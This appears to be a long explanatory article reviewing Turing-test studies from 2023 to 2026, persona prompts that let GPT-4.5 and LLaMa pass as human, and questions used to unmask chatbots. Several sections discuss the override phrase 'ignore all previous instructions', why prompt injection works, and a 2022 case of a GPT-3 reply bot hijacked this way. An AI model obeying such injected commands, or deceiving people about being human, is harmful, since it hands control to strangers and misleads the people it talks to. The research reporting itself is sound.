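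The 78% accuracy for logic and maths questions, compared with roughly 60% across all games in 2024, comes from a small sample. Only about 50 interrogators asked any kind of knowledge or reasoning question, and fewer still asked about logic or maths. Even with 50 games, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The 78% also appears to include games against ELIZA, which an interrogator can identify immediately with a simple sum. It may therefore be a poor measure of how well sums worked against GPT-4, which was prompted to be bad at maths.

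The ranking was not very stable either. In the first version of the 2023 paper, which Jones and Bergen released that October with data from fewer games, questions about the time and current events were among the most successful. In the final ranking, humour and human experience joined questions in other languages at the top. Interrogators also chose their own questions, so these figures don't show that any question caused better verdicts.

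### The reasons people gave

Interrogators paid more attention to witnesses' writing style than to their knowledge. In the 2023 study, Jones and Bergen classified 709 explanations and found that 35% concerned linguistic style and 27% social and emotional traits, such as humour or a lack of personality. In the controlled test, the shares were 43% and 24%, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. These categories are rough, since the two people who classified the reasons in 2024 agreed on only about half of the labels.

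The reasons often contradicted one another. Interrogators accused witnesses of being too formal and too informal, too wordy and too brief, too correct and unconvincingly incorrect. Some cues were misleading. In the 2023 study, interrogators often cited slang and abbreviations when they mistook a machine for a human, but rarely when they correctly identified a person. A plausible life story was a better sign, as interrogators often cited one for human witnesses but not for machines.

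Interrogators' confidence did not reliably indicate who was human. In the 2024 test, interrogators who judged GPT-4 to be human were 73% confident on average. When the witness was human, more confident interrogators were less accurate.

### Knowledge of language models and practice

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing how language models work helps people recognize them. In the final 2023 analysis, interrogators who reported more knowledge were more accurate (p = 0.012), mainly because those who reported none did worse than everyone else. The first version of the paper found no such effect, and neither did the controlled test of 2024 (p = 0.869).

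The 2023 result was fragile in any case. About 83% of the games in that analysis had a machine as the witness, so an interrogator who tended to answer "AI" would score well without being able to tell humans from machines. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the analysis with d′, which converts the share of machines caught and the share of humans wrongly flagged to a common scale and subtracts the second from the first. Knowledge had no significant effect on d′. That doesn't rule out a small effect, because nearly half of the participants played only one game, too few to measure anyone's skill well.

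The evidence that practice helps is stronger. In the final 2023 data, interrogators who had played more games were more accurate with both machines and humans, so greater suspicion alone does not explain their accuracy. The site revealed the witness's identity after each game, so players could learn from their mistakes. But people who were already good at the game may have chosen to play more. The controlled test could not separate these two explanations because everyone played only once.

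### What a two-party game can show

Without a known human for comparison, interrogators in a two-party game can make serious mistakes. In the controlled test, one interrogator was certain that GPT-4 was human because it had seemed to need time to look up Addis Ababa. Another was certain that a real person was an AI, partly because the replies were slow.

Verdicts also depend on how many machines people expect to meet. When few people were online, the public site repeatedly matched players with machines, and some players concluded that no other humans were there. Jones and Bergen excluded 2,104 games in which the interrogator's last three partners had all been machines, but still found a general bias towards "AI" verdicts. In the controlled test, three-quarters of the witnesses were machines, but the instructions said only that the partner would be a human or an AI. Interrogators who knew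 the true proportion would probably have answered "AI" more often, which would have lowered the scores of both machines and humans.

Self-selection affected the public games more than the controlled test. Players came through social media or because the game had gone viral, and nobody paid them to take it seriously. Some human witnesses on the San Diego site pretended to be AIs, which may have made humans seem less human than usual. AI21 Labs reported that players in France guessed correctly 71.3% of the time and players in India 63.5%, so the overall success rate depends partly on who played.

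The chats were short partly because players chose to end them early. On the public San Diego site, 32% of games ended within two minutes, although interrogators were allowed five. Interrogators also knew that they might be talking to a machine, and their only task was to find out. Jones and Bergen therefore expect people to miss even more machines in everyday life, where they may not be looking for them. But someone who becomes suspicious of an online acquaintance can keep asking questions for days.

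## The three-party Turing tests at San Diego, 2025 and 2026

The next experiments at San Diego were three-party tests, in which every interrogator had a person and a machine on the same screen. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two such experiments, with five-minute games. The version the journal PNAS published in May 2026 added a third, with fifteen-minute games.

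### The five-minute games

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates, with an average age of 21, and 158 Prolific workers, with an average age of 39. Each person played eight rounds in random order, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two conversations side by side, sent the first message in each, and had five minutes to divide between them. The interrogator then judged which conversation was with the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Unlike players on the public website, participants were not told between rounds whether they had been right, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

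After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages in each conversation, so a typical interrogator sent each witness about four questions or remarks.

The machine was one of six: GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without a persona prompt; GPT-4o without a persona; and ELIZA, which served as the weak machine. Jones and Bergen had chosen the two main models and the persona after trying seven models and five prompts. Both the persona and no-persona prompts stated that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the rules of the game, recent news, and facts that the human players would share, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. The prompts differed in their instructions on how to behave, with the persona prompt describing an introverted 19-year-old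 who knows internet culture and writes in slang. Software delayed every machine's replies according to the length of the messages.

| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific workers | Win rate, all | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
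| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

When GPT-4.5 used its persona, interrogators took it for the machine in 27% of games and took the real person for the machine in 73%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. Reversing every verdict would have made them right in 73% of games, so they were responding to some real difference between the witnesses but misreading it. One interrogator, 87% confident, wrote that witness A had "human vibes" and that witness B, who was the person, had "human imitation vibes".

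Jones and Bergen point out that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI. This is how a machine can seem more human than a real person. Real people differ in this respect too. If two humans played against each other, the one with the livelier manner might win most of the games without being any more human than the other.

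The evidence for LLaMa is weaker than for GPT-4.5, whose win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, and by that rule LLaMa with its persona also passed in both groups. But the undergraduates picked it as the human in only 49 of 108 games, or 45%. The margin of error for that sample is about nine percentage points either way, so the true rate could be as low as 36%, and LLaMa might have failed in a larger study.

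Across all six machines, the undergraduate interrogators were right in 61% of games, compared with 47% for the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground, such as campus lunch spots. The groups also differed in age and in how they took part, which could also explain the gap. Within the groups, neither age, nor knowledge of language models, nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who would do well.

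### What ELIZA rules out

A finding that interrogators could not tell a machine from a person could also result from a careless experiment. If every participant had clicked at random to collect the payment, every machine would have scored about 50%, and LLaMa's 56% would not be evidence that it seemed human. The games against ELIZA are a check on this, because ELIZA is easy to tell from a person. Interrogators identified the human in 77% of those games, so the set-up could reveal a large difference when there was one.

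Some interrogators may not have been trying. If attentive interrogators always recognized ELIZA and the rest clicked at random, ELIZA's 23% win rate would mean that 46% clicked at random, since random clicks are wrong half the time. That figure is an upper limit, because some interrogators chose ELIZA on purpose, thinking an AI would not be so sarcastic or rude. One rejected the real person for being too hostile.

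Random clicking pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it could have hidden part of a real difference between LLaMa and the human witnesses. It could not have produced GPT-4.5's 73%. If 46% of interrogators were guessing, the others must have picked GPT-4.5 as the human about 93% of the time.

The comparison with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, also shows that a model's strength alone helps it little in this test. Without a persona, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though both were instructed to pass as human.

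### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Four questions per witness is not many, and critics objected that a longer conversation might expose the machine. For the third experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games. Each game ran the full fifteen minutes because the interrogator could not end it early. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

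GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed, though GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50%. Interrogators were no more accurate in games with more messages.

GPT-4.5 had won 76% of its five-minute games against Prolific workers, so the best model's lead over the humans shrank. The experiment can't show whether the extra time or the change of model was responsible. LLaMa gives a cleaner comparison because it played Prolific workers with the same persona at both lengths. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, but with about 140 to 150 games at each length, that drop could easily be chance. Among the games with a five-minute limit, interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa in those that lasted longer (p = 0.0125), although they chose when to stop. Extra time may therefore help interrogators a little, but at fifteen minutes it had only brought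 them closer to 50% accuracy, and these results don't show how they would do after an hour or a week.

### Is a persona prompt a cheap trick?

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18. An obvious objection is that slang and lowercase letters fooled interrogators who expected an AI to write like a customer service agent. On this view, we can't infer anything about the underlying model from the result.

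Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions from someone, and that ELIZA also follows rules written by people. A developer could also train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt, and it would be odd if that changed the verdict on what the model can do. Their main argument is that the three-party design requires a machine to seem more human than the person beside it. They conclude that superficial tricks alone can't make a model succeed, although it may fail for superficial reasons.

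This last argument is weaker than it looks. If interrogators decide mostly by style, a superficial trick is enough to beat a real person who punctuates carefully. The Prolific results fit this worry. There, the models played a 19-year-old against people who were 39 on average, and both models did better than they did against real students. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well as the models if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

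The results also depended on the model, not just the persona prompt. With the same prompt, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time and LLaMa only 56%, a difference too large to put down to chance. The model also had to apply a page of general instructions to unscripted questions. Without the prompt, GPT-4.5 seems to have lacked the idea of how to behave. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

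The objection has some force against treating a pass as proof of human-like intelligence, since much of the result depends on tone. But it barely weakens the claim that people can't recognize a machine in a short chat, because anyone who wants to deceive strangers can easily write a persona prompt.

The persona prompt removed the differences that people look for between the machines' writing and a person's, but it left others that software could detect. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of conversations from these games to automatic judges. The human interrogators had been right in 68.5% of the pairs without a persona and 39.9% of those with one. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right in 89% of all pairs, and the persona hardly affected its accuracy.

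### What interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen sorted the interrogators' messages by type, and a game could count under several types at once.

| Type of message | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Small talk: daily activities, personal details | 61% |
| Social and emotional: opinions, feelings, humour, experiences | 50% |
| Asking directly whether the witness is human | 19% |
| Situational awareness: the weather, the game's interface | 13% |
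| Knowledge and reasoning, including current events | 12% |

Turing's sample dialogue included an addition problem and a request for a sonnet, but few interrogators now ask such questions. That may be sensible, because a good answer no longer suggests that the respondent is human.

Across the games, interrogators were right 53% of the time. They were most accurate in games where they said something strange, such as a made-up word or random keystrokes, or sent an override message like "ignore all previous instructions". They rarely did either. They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

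Questions about human experience did surprisingly poorly, given that they were associated with some of the most accurate verdicts in the two-party studies of 2023 and 2024. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about love and wind that they can easily imitate it. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the ranking reversed, since GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of text about love. Newer models may describe experiences more convincingly, or the earlier results may have been due to chance in small samples. Weather questions, by contrast, did badly both in 2023 and here.

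Among the interrogators, Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or invited the witness to say something taboo, while undergraduates more often asked about logic and maths. But the undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers with every type of message except one, so their advantage did not come only from choosing better questions.

### What gave the witnesses away

When interrogators explained their verdicts, 27% of the reasons were about the witness's writing style, such as a typo, and 23% were about the flow of the conversation. Many reported only a gut feeling.

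The reasons associated with the most accurate verdicts were less common. Interrogators tended to be right when they picked a witness as human because it did not know something "that any AI should know". They also tended to be right when they treated direct answers as a sign of a person, for instance after noticing that one witness always asked a question back.

Ignorance works as a sign of being human because a language model usually knows facts that most people don't, such as the boiling point of ethanol, and has to realize that it should hide this knowledge. Jones and Bergen remark that a machine now has to feign ignorance to pass. Turing expected something similar when he imagined a machine that deliberately got its sums wrong.

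Neither sign is reliable. One interrogator was 85% confident that a witness was human because it gave specific answers instead of vague ones, but the witness was LLaMa without a persona. Anyone can also prompt a model to feign ignorance, as Jones and Bergen did with GPT-4 in 2024.

### Good questions or good questioners?

Jones and Bergen warn against reading the results for strange remarks and override messages as advice, because interrogators again chose their own questions. The messages may have exposed the machines, perhaps by pushing them away from their usual kind of conversation, or the people who thought of sending them may have been better at the game regardless of what they typed.

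An invented example shows that the second explanation could account for the whole effect. Suppose that skilled interrogators play 200 of 1,000 games and are right in 80% of them, while ordinary interrogators play the other 800 and are right in 45%. Override messages don't affect anyone's accuracy, but skilled interrogators send them in 30% of their games and ordinary interrogators in only 2.5%.

| Interrogators | Games with an override message | Right | Games without one | Right |
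|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 60 | 48 (80%) | 140 | 112 (80%) |
| Ordinary | 20 | 9 (45%) | 780 | 351 (45%) |
| All | 80 | 57 (71%) | 920 | 463 (50%) |

In this example, an override message does not improve accuracy, as each row except the bottom one shows. The bottom row alone would make the message appear to add 21 percentage points. Ordinary interrogators who were taught to use the message would still be 45% accurate.

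Differences in skill between participants probably affect the real data, although nobody knows how much. The undergraduates were right more often than the Prolific workers and also asked more logic and maths questions, so combining the two groups will make those questions look useful even if they did nothing. There are signs that skill varied within the groups too. Undergraduates who thought they had done well generally had, but the same was not true of the Prolific workers.

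Two problems from the 2024 study also apply here. Interrogators may send an override message, like an accusation, only as a final check on a witness they already suspect. And about half of the 1,023 games were against ELIZA or a model without a persona, so a message that works well on average may be of little use against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

A randomized experiment could separate these explanations. Before each game, a computer would randomly assign the interrogator either a challenge, such as an override message or a line of nonsense, or an ordinary opener like "how's your day going?" The interrogator would send the same message to both witnesses, so that the human has to react to it too, and could then ask whatever they liked. Each person would play several games of both kinds. Skilled and unskilled interrogators would then send the challenge equally often, and any remaining difference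 in accuracy would come from the message. The analysis should count every game under its assigned message, even if the interrogator ignored the instruction, because otherwise self-selection would again bias the results.

All the machines should have persona prompts except ELIZA, which would serve as an attention check. The experimenters would need about 390 games of each kind against the persona-prompted models, or 780 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%. Jones and Bergen have already run more games than that.

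A second group of people could then read the transcripts and give their own verdicts. This would show whether the replies to a challenge contain evidence that any reader can use, or whether the person who asked has to follow up. Rathi, Bergen and Jones tried this method in *Judging the Judges*, on two-party games with ordinary, self-chosen questions. Readers were right 60% of the time and the original interrogators 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So asking the questions oneself gave at most a small advantage in those games, though the interrogators may have made little use of the chance to ask.

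### Why other three-party tests caught the machine

Two other three-party tests had very different results. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues, who ran that test, also describe one in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. Ten games are too few for a precise result, and it is unclear from the published description whether the interrogator talked to both witnesses at once. But someone guessing would get nine out of ten right only about 1% of the time. The interrogators in this second test said they identified the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person.

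Temtsin and colleagues argue that time limits may explain why the models passed at San Diego. Five minutes divided between two witnesses leaves little time for difficult questions, and a machine can use up that time by writing long replies. In their own study, interrogators had no time limit and took 14 minutes on average to identify the computer. Only 4 of the study's 74 games, which included games between a man and a woman, ended within five minutes.

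The fifteen-minute games at San Diego count against this explanation, because the models still passed even though these games lasted slightly longer than the average game against the computer in New Zealand. Temtsin and colleagues also found no significant link between the length of a game and the accuracy of the verdict, although they had only one mistaken verdict about the computer to analyse. Interrogators with no time limit can continue until they feel sure, which a fixed fifteen minutes doesn't always allow. That might account for a few percentage points, but hardly for the difference between 41% and 97%.

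The prompt is a more likely explanation. The Canterbury prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student and answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, yet make frequent grammatical errors and leave out punctuation. In the earlier San Diego studies, interrogators often gave excessive formality as a reason for calling a witness an AI. The model received no recent news or details of campus life, even though its interrogators came from the same university. The prompt also told it to pause before replying, which a language model can't do unless other software delays the message, as it did at San Diego.

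The San Diego results roughly show how much each difference matters. The closest match to the Canterbury machine is GPT-4o without a persona, which won 21% of its games. Switching to GPT-4.5, still without a persona, raised the win rate by about 15 percentage points to 36%, and adding the persona raised it by about another 37 points to 73%.

That still leaves a gap between the 79% of games in which San Diego interrogators caught GPT-4o and the 97% in which Canterbury interrogators caught GPT-4-Turbo. Differences in attention could explain this gap. San Diego interrogators missed ELIZA about as often as GPT-4o, so if their mistakes about ELIZA were mostly due to carelessness, their mistakes about GPT-4o may have been too. The Canterbury participants sat in a laboratory, practised with the chat program beforehand and played only once, while an experimenter watched over a video link. They were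 not experts, since Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students from the games against the computer.

The Canterbury test shows that attentive people can recognize an older model with a poor disguise, but not that they could recognize GPT-4.5 with a good one. Temtsin and colleagues call it premature to claim that language models have passed, and suggest that their result may extend to other models. The effect of the persona at San Diego is a strong reason to doubt that it does. Attentive interrogators might still do better than the San Diego participants did. To find out, researchers would need to give a current model the San Diego persona and test it in a laboratory with no time limit.

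### Newer models

No published experiment appears to have repeated the San Diego test with models from the second half of 2026. GPT-5 is the most recent model with a result in that format.

The closest comparable test is a three-party game from November 2026 in which a system imitated a particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues asked 20 friends and colleagues of one of the researchers to chat with both that researcher and the system, then decide which was the real one. They chose the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a human friend who was also imitating the researcher, and it won seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and 13 out of 20 is consistent with an accuracy anywhere from slightly below 50% to about 80%. This was a harder task for the system than the San Diego test because the interrogators knew the person it was imitating.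 But everyone had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a looser test. 17 people and 19 language models chatted in mixed groups, and everyone, including the models, judged everyone else. People and machines still sometimes mistook the models for humans. Since nobody chose between one human and one machine, the result can't be compared with a win rate.

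A more capable model may not win more often. GPT-5 had a lower win rate than GPT-4.5, though in longer games, and GPT-4.5 without a persona did barely better than ELIZA. As more interrogators learn that a chatbot can write in lowercase and make typos, the persona that worked in 2025 may also begin to look like a machine imitating a teenager, and prompt writers will need a different approach.

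## Nonsense, trick questions and commands to ignore instructions

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) argued that odd questions would always expose a machine that had not lived as people do. He suggested asking the human and the machine to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name of a teddy bear or a glamorous film star. He called such questions subcognitive because the answers come from associations people make unconsciously.

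"Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal because it brings to mind "ugh", "thug", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because, although it contains "ugly", it also suggests "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. A machine can't look these words up, and its programmers can't enter the associations in advance because an interrogator can always invent another word. Questions about ordinary words work too. French would rate dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places, although no dictionary mentions that children hide in them.

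The interrogator would first put 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of people and average their ratings. She would then ask both witnesses the same questions and pick the one closer to the average as the human. French also proposed comparing reaction times. He thought Turing's game detects only human intelligence, so he did not conclude that machines can't be intelligent. In his parable, islanders who have seen no flying animal except seagulls agree to certify a flying machine only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar, a test that helicopters and bats fail.

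### Can word statistics replace experience?

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, agreed that the Turing test was too strict, but denied that a program needs a body to answer French's questions. He used the search engine AltaVista, which covered about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a film star's name, he took the pages containing "actress" and "glamorous" and calculated the share in which a word beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress". The share was 1 page in 12,216 for the film star, 4 in 21,682 for an accountant in a film, and 421 in 508,833 for a teddy bear. He converted these shares into ratings of 1, 2 and 10 on a scale he had fixed beforehand, and the ratings fell in the same order as French's own. However, the first two ratings rest on a total of five pages.

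French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, pointed out that the method would give "Fluviana" exactly the same ratings as "Flugly". They also tried it on new questions. When 26 students rated lawyers as various things, they put "slimeballs" near the top, while the program put it last, just below "bastards" and "kangaroos". The program also rated "John" the best of 20 names for a father and also for a mother, since pages that mention fathers usually mention mothers too.

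They added that an interrogator could expose even a much better program by testing it beforehand and keeping only the questions it got wrong. This is a good tactic, but it weakens French's original claim, because the interrogator needs access to each new machine in advance to find out whether any such questions exist.

Language models have since made a fairer test possible. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave five models two sets of 50 questions that Italian speakers had already answered. In the first set, participants saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, was closer in meaning. The models agreed with individual participants 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, and only one result was significantly above chance. In the second set, the choice was between two real words as matches for an invented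 one, and the best results were between 58% and 60%. Telling the models to answer as a young native speaker of Italian made no measurable difference.

Two participants picked at random would have given the same answer only about 58% of the time, so these scores are less poor than they seem. On the second set, several models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

The first set shows why French wanted so many questions. A typical participant sided with the majority on about 70% of the questions, and a model answering at chance, as GPT-4o roughly did, would side with it on 50%. With one question, a judge would identify the human about 60% of the time, and with all 50 questions, about 98%.

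The same rule would usually fail against fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by the short strings of letters in it. It agreed with participants 66% of the time on the first set, so it was closer to the average than most participants were. The comparison favors fastText because the experimenters used its scores to choose the words. Still, fastText learned only from text, so a lack of bodily experience can't fully explain the language models' lower scores. All five language models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

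Other results are mixed. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented words whose meanings speakers of several languages could partly guess. Inventing such words requires some of the feeling for sound that French thought machines would lack. However, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 models exaggerated how strongly people connect words with smell and taste.

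### The one-word Turing test

In *A Minimal Turing Test*, McCoy and Ullman (2018) limited the conversation to one word. They asked people to imagine standing beside a smart robot and choosing a word to convince a judge, who would spare whichever seemed human. The 936 contestants gave 428 different words, most often "love" (134 people), "compassion" (33), "human" (30) and "please" (25). The researchers then showed pairs drawn from ten of the words to 2,084 other people, who had to say which word came from the human.

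"Poop" did best on average, "love" was also near the top, and "robot" came last. "Human" was a popular choice but did badly, perhaps because judges thought a real person would avoid anything so obvious. McCoy and Ullman suggest that "poop" won because a taboo word provokes an emotion rather than just naming one, as "love" does.

No machine took part, so the study measures what people believe to be human. An operator who reads it can tell a bot to answer "poop". *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, included machines in a related task, which gave people and older models such as GPT-3 a word and asked for the first word that came to mind. Judges attributed 47% of the machines' words and 42% of the people's words to a machine, so a judgment of "machine" had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

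### Why an odd message can expose a language model

One reason is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers reward answers that raters find helpful, and nearly every message in that training is a request of some kind. If a stranger types "fjdksl", the model may therefore treat this as a request, politely ask what the stranger meant and offer to help. A person might write "what" or hit some random keys. This difference is one of habit, and a line in a persona prompt may remove it. It may explain why strange remarks were associated with accurate verdicts at San Diego, though interrogators there chose their own questions.

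Letter puzzles are awkward for a model because it receives text as tokens instead of letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason models long failed to count the r's in "strawberry". Tokens are chunks of text based on frequency, not meaning or spelling. For example, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o reads "glass" as one token but splits "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", and "glisten" into "g" and "listen". To name the fourth letter of "glisten", the model must have learned how the token "listen" is spelled. Telling the model to act human does not help it find the right letter, because that doesn't give it the ability it lacks.

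An override message tells a witness to drop its hidden instructions, which a model has and a human does not. It can work because the model reads its instructions and the conversation as one continuous text. Markers show where the operator's instructions end and the stranger's message begins, but the model has to learn from training that the operator's part carries more authority. If it has not learned this well, it may obey the stranger.

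Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for insults or dangerous advice. A witness that answers a crude joke with a short lecture on respect will look like an assistant. But people refuse things too, and in "Human or Not?" testing for refusals did only about three points better than average. Operators can also choose a model retrained to refuse less.

### A single question for ChatGPT

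Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Bot or Human?*, tried to turn such weaknesses into a test that needed only one question. They looked for tasks that people find easy and models find hard, and gave these examples:

- **Counting.** How many t's are there in "eeooeotetto"? The answer is 3, and GPT-3.5 said 4.
- **Substitution.** Spell "peach" with m for p, a for e, n for a, g for c and o for h. The answer is "mango", and GPT-3.5 wrote "mnong".
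- **Random editing.** Remove any two 1s from 0110010011, in three different ways. One correct answer is 00010011. GPT-3.5 offered 01001011, which has the right length but one 1 too many.
- **Searching.** Count the islands in a small grid, where neighbouring filled squares belong to the same island.
- **Text pictures.** Pick out the cats among four pictures made of keyboard characters, turn such a picture the right way up, or find its missing piece.

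They also tried the opposite, using questions that models can answer but most people can't. For example, they tested memory by asking for the capitals of all the US states, and calculation by asking for the product of two four-digit numbers. They accepted any product within 10% of the correct answer.

| Task | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 reasoning step by step | GPT-4 writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
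| Counting | 100% | 21% | 33% | 100% |
| Substitution | 100% | 8% | 56% | 100% |
| Random editing | 100% | 6% | 13% | 100% |
| Searching | 100% | 7% | 10% | 100% |
| Text pictures: select | 100% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Text pictures: rotate | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Text pictures: missing piece | 94% | 25% | 27% | 0% |
| Memory | 6% | 99% | 99% | – |
| Calculation | 2% | 99% | 99% | – |

The human scores come from only ten people, who answered ten questions of each type. They had 30 seconds for the editing and picture tasks and ten seconds for most other questions. A perfect score from such a small group doesn't show that people in general almost never fail. Still, GPT-4 scored far below the human group when it answered directly.

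The last column already showed that models could pass most of the test by writing code. GPT-4 got everything right on four of the tasks when a person told it to write a program instead of answering directly. Wang and colleagues expected that future models might recognize by themselves when to write code or use vision, and they recommended also monitoring users' clicks and typing. The picture tasks stayed hard the longest, and even GPT-4o, which can process images, managed only the simplest of them.

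### Letter puzzles in 2025 and 2026

Letter questions are older than language models. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ended in 2020 without anyone winning its grand prize, as Jones and Bergen note. The 2018 selection transcripts from AISB (2018), the British society that ran the contest, include a question about how many letters "abracadabra" has. The chatbot Aidan replied "26 letters", apparently giving the size of the alphabet.

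By 2025, the easiest of these questions, counting a letter in a word, had become much less useful for detecting language models. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on words of four to ten letters. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time, but correctly located its first appearance 65% of the time and its last 63%.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025, leading models correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" but made mistakes when the word was misspelled with an extra r or replaced by an invented word. The examples were selected from a few attempts, so they don't give a failure rate. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question, which would make that question useless as a challenge.

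*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores for eight fairly small models that anyone can download. After seeing four worked examples, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 gave the correct length of a word or string of letters 70% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter version did so 96% of the time. Most of the larger models in the study scored at least 90% on recognizing palindromes and on saying whether a word contained a given letter.

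The models did far worse at copying the text between two numbered positions in a long passage, where the best scored 6.75%. A wrong answer doesn't point to a machine, though, because the passages ran to thousands of characters and few people would count through them for a stranger. Getting it right suggests that somebody used a program.

Researchers disagree about how much tokens contribute to the remaining errors. Uzan and Pinter found that models made more counting mistakes with longer words and higher counts, but that the number of tokens in a word hardly predicted these mistakes. When a model had to locate a letter, long tokens were associated with more errors. Larni and colleagues found that models often did better on random strings than on English words of the same length, probably because random strings break into smaller tokens. Both results fit the view that tokens hide spelling,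 but that the difficulty varies with the task.

Neither study tested people, so neither gives a likelihood ratio. A puzzle of this kind may still expose a small or old model. But the better small models make so few mistakes on the simplest puzzles that a hurried person might make as many. A model that runs a line of code to solve them makes none.

### Questions that machines pass and people fail

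Wang and colleagues' memory and calculation questions seem less likely to become useless as AI improves, because better models will only answer them more accurately. GPT-4 passed the memory questions 99% of the time and people passed them 6% of the time, so GPT-4 was about 16 times as likely as a person to pass.

A model can easily fail questions that are too hard for most people on purpose. Telling a model to count letters correctly doesn't make it able to, but one sentence in the persona prompt is enough to make it say "no idea lol" when someone asks for the product of 4,817 and 3,962. If a disguised model always declines, the only witnesses who answer correctly are people, including those using a calculator, so the test flags only humans as machines.

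A model playing ignorant needs a rough idea of what an ordinary person knows, since a character who doesn't know the capital of France is no more convincing than one who can list every Intel processor. GPT-4.5 seems to have managed this in the short chats at San Diego, where Jones and Bergen list questions about specialized fields among the interrogators' strategies.

This design therefore catches only bots whose operators have made no effort to disguise them. That may be useful against crude spam, but a question that people can't answer also annoys the real people who receive it.

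### Override messages on social media

The clearest public case of an account obeying a command to ignore its instructions dates from September 2022, when Twitter users noticed that an account run by remoteli.io, a site for remote jobs, used GPT-3 to write its replies. They used such commands to get it to make absurd claims and threats. The trick showed that a stranger could take control of a bot, but it didn't unmask one, because the account was openly automated.

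Covert accounts are harder to verify. In June 2024, a widely shared post appeared to show a pro-Trump account on X publishing its own Russian-language prompt, with an error message about expired ChatGPT credits. The message did not look like a real OpenAI error and had the wrong model name, so it was probably a hoax. That summer, users also shared exchanges in which political accounts answered a command to ignore their instructions with a poem or a recipe. Some of these accounts may well have been bots, but anyone can edit a screenshot, and a person can write a silly poem as a joke. Proof would have to come from the platform's records or the operator.

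In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a way to make models resist commands to ignore their instructions. The models are trained to rank instructions by source, so that the operator's take priority over the user's. OpenAI said that GPT-4o mini, released that July, was the first model to use the method. A model trained this way should treat such a command as an odd remark and answer in character. The training makes the model less likely to obey but can't guarantee that it won't, because the model still processes the operator's and user's messages as one text.

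Whether an account obeys a command to ignore its instructions is better evidence of how carefully someone built a bot than of whether the account is a bot. Writing a poem on demand suggests an old or carelessly built system, unless a person is writing it as a joke. A person and a well-prepared model would both send a puzzled reply.

### How real people respond to nonsense

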